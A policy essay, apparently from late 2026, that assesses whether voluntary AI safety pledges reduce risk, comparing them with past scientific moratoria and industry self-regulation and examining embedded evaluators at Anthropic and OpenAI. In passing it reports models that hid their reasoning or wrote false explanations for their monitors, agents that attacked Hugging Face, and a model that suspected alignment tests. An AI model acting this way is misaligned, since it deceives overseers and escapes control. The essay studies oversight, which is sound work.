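Anthropic's November steps were the only precautions not prompted by a particular incident or test result, so they are the best evidence that at least one company meant what it said about pacing. They are weaker evidence that a letter can cause a slowdown, because the man who wrote the essays also runs the company. His beliefs about the danger could explain both the essays and the delay.

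It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay does not cover the rest of its research and development. A commenter below StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on their later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish its training schedules from before and after the decision.

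If, as METR estimates, Anthropic now makes in six months the progress that used to take it a year, a six-week delay would stretch that to seven and a half months. Anthropic would still be moving 1.6 times as fast as a year earlier. Amodei is right that six weeks is substantial in a race between companies a few months apart, but the delay would offset only part of the speedup.

The essay also weakens the charge that Amodei wants a slowdown in exchange for legal protection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability for injuries, that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. An executive who mainly wanted protection would probably not ask for all three.

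### Slower release and slower development

A developer can delay a release without slowing development. If it finishes a model and keeps it from customers for two months, its engineers can still use that model every day to build the next one. They may even work faster, because computers that would have served customers are free for research. The delay protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but not from a model that escapes during training or testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

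This distinction became urgent inside the companies in November 2026. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written false explanations for the people monitoring them.

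Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would look like restraint from outside, since fewer powerful models would reach the public, but development could continue at the same speed. Companies can still use the models they don't release. An unreleased version of Claude had already helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

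Anthropic's spokesperson conceded the point, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases, but that reply doesn't cover what happens before a release.

Secret development can also make the race worse. When companies release their models, each can see roughly how far along its rivals are. If they stop releasing them, every developer has to guess, and one that fears its rivals are far ahead is more likely to race. Outsiders judging whether a call for a slowdown has worked should therefore look first at training runs and the internal use of models, and only then at release dates. At present, they depend largely on the companies for information about training runs and internal use.

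### Two scientific moratoria

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work voluntarily. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory did so. The pause ended in February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

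The signers of that letter were asking colleagues to join them in giving something up, unlike most signers of the 2023 pause letter. Several were among the people best able to do the experiments. Berg had already postponed one of his own that would have put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into a common gut bacterium.

A later pause, on research into H5N1 bird flu, also held but came too late to prevent the work that had caused the alarm. Two teams, one in the Netherlands and one led from Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day halt to such experiments. They extended the halt and lifted it a year later. By then both teams had published their results. The argument about safety continued, and in October 2014 the US government stopped funding some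 experiments of this kind for three years.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A small number of academic laboratories | A few dozen specialist laboratories | A handful of American companies, with Chinese developers some months behind |
| Who paid for it | Mostly governments and charities | Mostly governments | Investors and customers |
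| Length of the pause | About seven months | 60 days planned, a year in practice | No joint pause; from 11 days to several weeks at single companies |
| Money at stake | Little at the time | Little | Anthropic's share sale alone raised $81 billion |

Money helps explain why AI developers find it harder to stop. The number of laboratories does not, because there are fewer AI developers than there were flu laboratories. A biologist who waited seven months in 1974 might have lost credit for a discovery, but would still have had a job and a laboratory. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, did not yet exist. If the same letter had appeared ten years later, its signers would have been asking companies to disappoint their shareholders.

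Government funders could also penalize researchers. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research in both fields and could refuse money to anyone who ignored its rules. It issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976, and in 2013 American flu researchers had to wait for new federal funding rules after colleagues elsewhere were free to resume work. For a scientist who depends on grants, losing them would easily be a penalty greater than 1.

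Berg and his colleagues also made clear how their pause would end, by calling for an international meeting to decide what should happen next. A laboratory that stopped therefore knew that it would meet its rivals within months. The 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause, but no one had the job of deciding whether developers could safely resume. Anthropic has a date, January 2027, and will judge for itself whether it has met its own standard.

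Frontier developers have no equivalent of a grant agency, though large investors could play part of that role by selling their shares when a company took reckless risks. Investors at least did not punish Anthropic for waiting, as its shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day Amodei published his second essay. But many things can move the share price of a company that has been public for eleven days, and investors may just have expected a six-week delay to cost it very little.

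## What voluntary safety programmes achieved in other industries

AI developers have made nearly all their safety promises since the middle of 2023, too recently to tell whether the promises have prevented a serious accident. Chemical, nuclear and tobacco companies made comparable promises decades ago, and economists and judges have since examined the results. The best statistical evidence comes from the chemical industry, where more than a thousand companies stayed out of the voluntary programme, so researchers could compare them with those that joined.

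### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans, who had already begun to distrust chemical companies, blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite figures showing that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In October 1989, its main US trade association launched Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

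The practices covered how a company organised its work and set no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. No outsider had to check the assessments. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

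King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other companies. US factories have to report these emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

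Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did reduce some pollution, but mostly at companies that hadn't joined.

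When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, they could no longer distinguish the effect of membership from zero. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, which limited that test's ability to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look worse by comparison. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

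King and Lenox also describe how such a programme could shift liability. If every company has the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed accepted practice, so membership becomes "a form of insurance against future mishaps". They didn't test whether this defence worked in court, but critics expect AI developers to get the same protection from the Accord's audits.

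### Poor performers that join for cover

A company with a bad record has the most to gain from that insurance. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to join if they polluted more than others of their size and type. Economists call this adverse selection, where a scheme that can't keep out poor performers tends to attract them. Companies also had other motives. Large companies joined more often, and so did those whose names or brands a sample of business students recognised, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's poor reputation.

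Adverse selection also makes a programme's effect hard to measure. Suppose companies with old plants can cut emissions by only 2% a year, companies with new plants cut them by 6%, and the programme has no effect on either. If 80% of members have old plants but only 30% of non-members do, members will cut emissions by 2.8% a year on average and non-members by 4.8%. Someone who compared only these averages could wrongly conclude that the programme had slowed its members' progress.

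Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, corrected for this by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. If officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow may have more reason to join Responsible Care, and its Louisiana plant then joins too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions, so if they change after Dow joins for this reason, the programme is the likely cause. The researchers also used trade association membership before 1989, because those companies had joined for other benefits, such as lobbying, and Responsible Care came with the membership.

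The study applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

That figure depends a good deal on the sample and method. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members polluted about 20% more than non-members, but correcting for the kind of company that joined reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, which may be wrong. Neither version of the study found the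 reduction that members had promised.

In the earlier version, the dirtiest plants were the most likely to improve after joining, while cleaner ones were more likely to rely on the programme's reputation and do nothing. Joining to avoid scrutiny may therefore do less damage than critics fear if the worst companies learn from the better ones.

Researchers still disagree about voluntary programmes in general. Some economists credit these programmes with real cuts in pollution, while others consider them useless or harmful (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

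### Fewer accidents at the same companies

The two economists reached a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership of Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* describe the accidents as those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. When they matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but members had fewer accidents under both methods, and even the smaller estimated reduction was worth $180 million a year.

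The contrast may exist because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company will readily take advice that saves it money. By the same reasoning, a voluntary programme should do more to stop AI agents from damaging their developer's systems than to stop them from attacking someone else's.

Nobody could repeat these studies on frontier developers, because there are too few developers. The accident figures imply about 4.3 serious accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme. If six developers each had serious accidents as often as one of those plants, the six together would have one about every four years. A programme that cut the rate by 69% would lengthen that interval to about 13 years, and it would take decades to tell the improvement from luck. AI agents cause minor incidents far more often, so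 researchers could count those instead. But AI developers still choose much of what they disclose, whereas chemical plants must report their emissions by law and in a standard form.

Responsible Care became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member needed independent third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme improve.

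The pollution findings therefore apply to a programme without outside checks. They are stronger evidence against the Dumfries House Principles than against the Accord, whose signers have agreed to hire auditors.

### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear power companies built a stricter system after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter. Every US nuclear utility belongs to the institute and pays dues to fund it. The institute inspects each plant periodically, accredits training, and analyses faults at one plant so that others can avoid them. Utility executives sit on its board, though the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that a council drawn mainly from outside the industry advises them.

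The institute cannot shut down a plant, but it can report its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can. King and Lenox write that it had done so twice, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They draw on the work of Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail and considered it highly successful, partly because the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

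Operators also have a financial reason to watch one another. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own liability insurance covers, every other reactor operator has to contribute. In a blog post on why the institute is so effective, Jack Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were insuring each other. He adds that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The main insurer for damage to the plants themselves is a mutual, owned by its customers (*The NTPL Insurance Market Today*), so careless operators cost careful ones money there too.

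Suppose six AI developers had such a pool, and one developer's model did $13 billion of damage, of which that developer's own insurance covered $1 billion. If all six shared the rest equally, each would pay $2 billion. Five of them would be paying for someone else's mistake, so the developers would have a strong reason to inspect one another beforehand and to report any that refused to fix a fault.

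Reactors became much more reliable in the decades after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much the institute contributed, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and there were no operators outside the institute to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that the lack of a comparison group is common in industries with few companies, where nearly every company joins a programme at once. The Accord will be hard to study for the same reason.

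| | US chemicals, 1990s | US nuclear power | Frontier AI under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 companies | Every operator | Six companies |
| Similar companies outside | More than 1,300 | None | Very few |
| Who checks members | Members themselves | The institute's inspectors | An auditor that each company hires |
| Worst penalty | Expulsion, never used | Shutdown by the NRC | None specified |
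| Do other members pay for a large accident? | No | Yes | No |

The frontier AI industry is closer in size to nuclear power than to chemicals, and a handful of companies can supervise one another more easily than hundreds can. But most nuclear utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so one could tell another about a faulty valve without losing business. An AI developer that explained a failed test to a rival might reveal how its best model worked. Reactors also change slowly, so inspectors can use what they learn for many years, whereas AI developers often replace a model within months.

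The institute's supporters don't present it as a substitute for government regulation. James Ellis, its former chief executive, wrote in a presentation at Stanford that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient". After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted such a body in addition to strong federal regulation. The institute and the regulator still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

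Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could set up inspections similar to the institute's if the standards body they discussed in September goes ahead. They couldn't set up the rest themselves, because only Congress can create a regulator with the power to close a data centre.

### When companies act on promises to police themselves

A regulator can also affect whether companies keep the promises they make individually. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. For most of that time, the EPA offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel examined when a promise to do this improved compliance.

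Facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises reform to escape a penalty has got what it wanted once the threat passes, whereas one that volunteers is more likely to mean it. Regular inspections then give the volunteer a reason to keep up the work.

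Facilities with poor records were also significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so self-regulation was least useful for the companies that most needed to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The study shares a weakness with most research on inspections. Neither the promises nor the inspections were randomly assigned, so facilities that received more attention from regulators may have differed in other ways from those that received less. The study also checked the promises against years of records kept under a detailed law, and no comparable records exist for AI.

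If the results carry over, they are discouraging for the Accord. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating them, and no agency routinely inspects any of the signers. An investigation may bring close scrutiny, but only temporarily. Anthropic's unprompted delay of its next model in November fits the more hopeful pattern better, though the company was still under investigation. The finding about poor records suggests that outsiders should expect least from a developer with a weak record, such as xAI.

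### The tobacco companies' Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954, US tobacco companies and growers' associations ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*. Experiments on mice had recently linked smoking to cancer. The signers replied that there was no proof, and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and a board of disinterested advisers.

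The companies did set up the research committee, but much of the work it funded had little to do with the dangers of smoking. In a 1989 survey of scientists who had received its grants, only one in six said their research was related to smoking and health. Some of the companies' own chemists had concluded in 1953 that the evidence tended to confirm a link with lung cancer, but the companies publicly denied the link for more than four decades.

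The tobacco companies' statement probably helped them at first. Cigarette sales dipped in 1953 and 1954 but soon recovered. Filter cigarettes, which smokers believed were safer, explain at least part of the recovery, so nobody can say how much the statement contributed.

The advertisement's legal consequences came much later. Florida's lawyers cited it in a 1995 suit to recover the state's medical costs, and it became a trial exhibit in a similar case in Minnesota. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 other states about $206 billion over 25 years. The federal government sued under racketeering law in 1999. The companies argued that their pledges in the Frank Statement were true when made and that they had kept them. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler nevertheless found that in the 1950s they had begun a joint campaign to deny a link between smoking and disease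 that they acknowledged in internal documents.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), Kessler recalled that her ruling contained over 4,000 findings of fact and rested on "overwhelming evidence". The Frank Statement was therefore a small part of the case. It gave the government an early public promise to compare with decades of private memos, which were the most damaging evidence. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids records that an appeals court unanimously upheld the companies' liability in 2009. *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* dates the first newspaper advertisements correcting the companies' claims to November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

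The 1998 settlement came 44 years after the advertisement, and a cost that far in the future does little to deter anyone. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar due in 44 years is worth about five cents today. The executives who signed the advertisement in 1954 had left their companies long before the settlement.

AI developers are unlikely to wait as long as tobacco companies did. Smoking takes decades to kill, and smokers who fell ill could seldom prove which cigarettes were responsible. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators could trace the attack, and a nonprofit sued within about three months. Slower harms, such as a gradual loss of human control over AI systems, might be as hard to trace to one company as lung cancer was.

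The letters also differ in content. Tobacco executives denied a danger that their scientists had recognised, whereas AI executives have publicly warned of dangers greater than any their products have yet caused, which is hard to call a cover-up. A closer parallel to tobacco would be a developer that assured the public its controls worked after its own staff had reported that they didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far avoided this with their strongest unreleased models, which neither company has described as safe.

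The tobacco companies also stayed in business long enough to pay, largely by charging smokers more. A developer that caused a sudden catastrophe might not have enough money to pay damages, and its letters would then be of little use to its victims.

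## Conditions under which commitments reduce risk

The nuclear operators' institute has inspectors, a regulator that can act on their findings, and members who share the bill for a large accident. Responsible Care had none of these in the 1990s. Together with the record of AI developers since 2023, the contrast suggests six conditions under which a voluntary commitment is likely to reduce risk:

1. The signer names an act specific enough that two honest observers would agree on whether it had kept its word.
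2. Keeping the promise takes money, time, computing power or freedom that the signer would not otherwise have given up.
3. Someone the signer does not control can check whether it kept the promise, and can publish the answer.
4. The signer loses something if it breaks the promise.
5. Every developer able to cause the harm makes the same promise, or the promise works without them.
6. After an accident, the signer owes at least as much as it would have owed without the promise.

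### Which conditions are necessary

Added cost and coverage are necessary. The other four conditions make success more likely, and some of them become necessary in particular circumstances.

A promise can't reduce risk unless somebody acts differently because of it, which takes at least a little time or money. A promise to continue a precaution that the company already takes is a hard case, because it requires nothing extra at signing but may require a great deal later. Anthropic's old promise to pause training became expensive in this way. The relevant measure is therefore the time or money needed to keep the promise when the signer would most like to break it.

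A commitment that covers only some developers can reduce total risk, but it can also increase it if rivals respond by hurrying. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If one developer alone adopts better controls and halves its own risk, the total falls to 8.7%. But if the controls also slow that developer down, and its four rivals hurry to take its customers, an increase in each rival's risk from 2% to just 2.3% would bring the total to 9.8%, slightly more than before. A promise to slow down for a year may cause this problem, but a promise to secure one's own tests usually won't, because it gives rivals little reason to hurry.

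A vague promise can still reduce risk if the signer takes it seriously. A chief executive who has promised to be prudent, and means it, may hold back a model that a less scrupulous executive would sell. But rivals cannot rely on a vague promise, so a promise meant to persuade other developers to slow down too must commit the signer to a specific act.

A promise to do something specific can also be useless. A developer might run a promised safety test before every release, and an outsider might confirm it, but the result means little if the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour because of it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still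 answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. A promise to run this test could meet all six conditions and still produce a result that is hard to interpret. The conditions help to predict whether a company will keep a promise and whether keeping it will change anything, but engineers still have to work out whether the promised act makes a model safer.

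Outside verification isn't always necessary. The biologists who put off their experiments in 1974 kept to the pause without inspectors. AI developers have far more money at stake, so they need verification more. Publishing all the findings immediately could do harm, though. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details before Anthropic's engineers had seen them could have helped a thief.

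A developer is more likely to keep a promise when the expected loss from being caught exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by breaking a promise and lose $30 million if anyone found out. At a 25% chance of discovery, its expected loss is $7.5 million, so it breaks the promise. If an evaluator raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss is $15 million and the developer keeps the promise. It would be better to penalise a company for failing to repair a fault than for having one reported, because if customers leave whenever an evaluator reports a fault, the developer will look for evaluators who report none.

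Undiminished liability is the least necessary of the six conditions, because the demanding safe harbour described earlier relieved a developer of all liability and still made everyone else better off. It still matters because a promise that meets it can't have reduced risk by making victims pay more, and the developer keeps whatever financial reason it already had to be careful.

### Why evaluators work from inside

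The fullest attempt to meet the verification condition is the embedded evaluator. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can also do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. Much of the risk depends on things outside testers of a finished model never see, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm.

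An embedded evaluator usually starts from a safety claim. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines several claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. The evaluator looks for evidence against each claim in training records, monitoring logs and its own experiments.

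A clean report is stronger evidence of safety when the evaluator could see more of the system. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious fault. An evaluator with wide access would find the fault 60% of the time, while one who may examine only part of the system would find it 20% of the time. If neither ever raises a false alarm, a clean report from the first lowers the chance of a fault to about 4%, and a clean report from the second lowers it only to about 8%. A jury might give the two reports similar weight, so a developer that grants only narrow access could get most of the legal benefit with little improvement in safety.

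### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

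OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

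Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to that. Transluce's staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and OpenAI approved the individuals before they started. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

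| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like for six METR staff | Selected models, data, systems and staff |
| Scope | METR's assessments of models and safety practices | One or two defined projects for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information, but can't veto a report | OpenAI can seek it for non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
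| Delay | METR published its October findings on 5 November | OpenAI can ask for a delay before publication |
| Funding | Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced, but Transluce can take concerns to a board committee |

Anthropic's terms provide better access, and its arrangement is meant to continue, whereas OpenAI's assessors have weeks or months. One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that it uses four organisations, so if one became too friendly with the company, the other three might notice.

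Redaction can weaken an outside assessment even when the evaluators can state their conclusions freely. METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern because helping rivals go faster would also increase risk. METR was allowed to say that its conclusions depended on missing evidence and to list what kinds were missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

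At OpenAI, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a larger gap. Transluce will test at least one such model but can publish results only on released ones. At both companies, the models that worry staff most are unreleased. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a restriction quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

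A short delay before publication is easier to defend. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, give a developer time to fix a problem before outsiders read about it. A fixed limit, like the 90 days security researchers often give software makers, would stop the developer from using repairs as an excuse to bury a report.

Neither company has given evaluators the power to hold back a model. The closest thing is Transluce's right to go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development. For example, if an evaluator finds 60% of serious faults and managers fix half of those, the company removes 30% of serious faults. If managers had to fix 90% of the faults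 the evaluator finds before release, the company would remove 54%, even if the evaluator were no more skilled.

### Are the evaluators independent?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

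METR's published work is the best reply. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR disagreed with the company again that November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

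METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in both reviews, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would not have done. However, it also agreed in both that the risk of catastrophe was low. Telling a company to stop is harder, and nobody has yet seen METR do it or how Anthropic would respond.

The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. METR would presumably say so publicly, and the company would be embarrassed, but Altman's promise suggests that embarrassment may achieve little. Once the assessors published OpenAI's terms, several critics compared them with what he had promised. One of them, the former OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI has so far defended its terms, which are narrower than the promise.

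Another weakness is that employees may be afraid to speak to outside evaluators. At the end of September, OpenAI fired Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and two colleagues for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside the company, but not those who go to a private third party, according to the lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Nobody outside knows exactly what the three shared, so the dismissals may have been justified, but they still give employees a good reason to hesitate before warning an evaluator about something outside its agreed scope. A clause that lets any employee speak to an embedded evaluator about safety, without asking a manager first, would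 remove much of that fear.

Evaluators may also have financial reasons to go easy on the companies they assess. Karpf predicted that they would end up applying for jobs at those companies. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which would help if the periods are long enough. Goodfire is the hardest of OpenAI's four assessors to call independent. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which supports its independence, but it is still awkward for a firm to criticise a client that wants to own it.

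Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should produce and publish as much evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face makes the related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Publishing evidence seems the right answer to the charge that evaluators are too friendly, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. Unfortunately, redaction damages this answer most. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR had to publish its Anthropic assessment without most of its best evidence.

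### Four texts compared

The table applies the six conditions to four of the letters. The marks for Amodei's promise are based on his September text, and those for the Accord take into account the dates companies agreed on in December.

| Condition | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators | The Accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific act | Not met | Met | Met | Not met |
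| Added cost | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Outside verification and publication | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Consequence for breach | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Coverage | Partly met | Met | Met | Unclear |
| Liability at least as high | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |

*Pacing the Frontier* fails the first four conditions because its signers promise nothing themselves and instead ask the US government to act. It partly meets the coverage condition because its signers want an international effort, which could include Chinese developers if governments ever set it up. It meets the liability condition because the signers ask for no legal protection.

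Employees can't commit their companies, but they can make promises about their own work. The signers could have promised not to help train any model more powerful than today's best until a named evaluator had published a review of the developer's safeguards. That promise is specific, and signers might lose their jobs for keeping it. If they also agreed that the evaluator would publish the names of those who kept working without a review, the letter would meet the conditions on verification and consequences as well.

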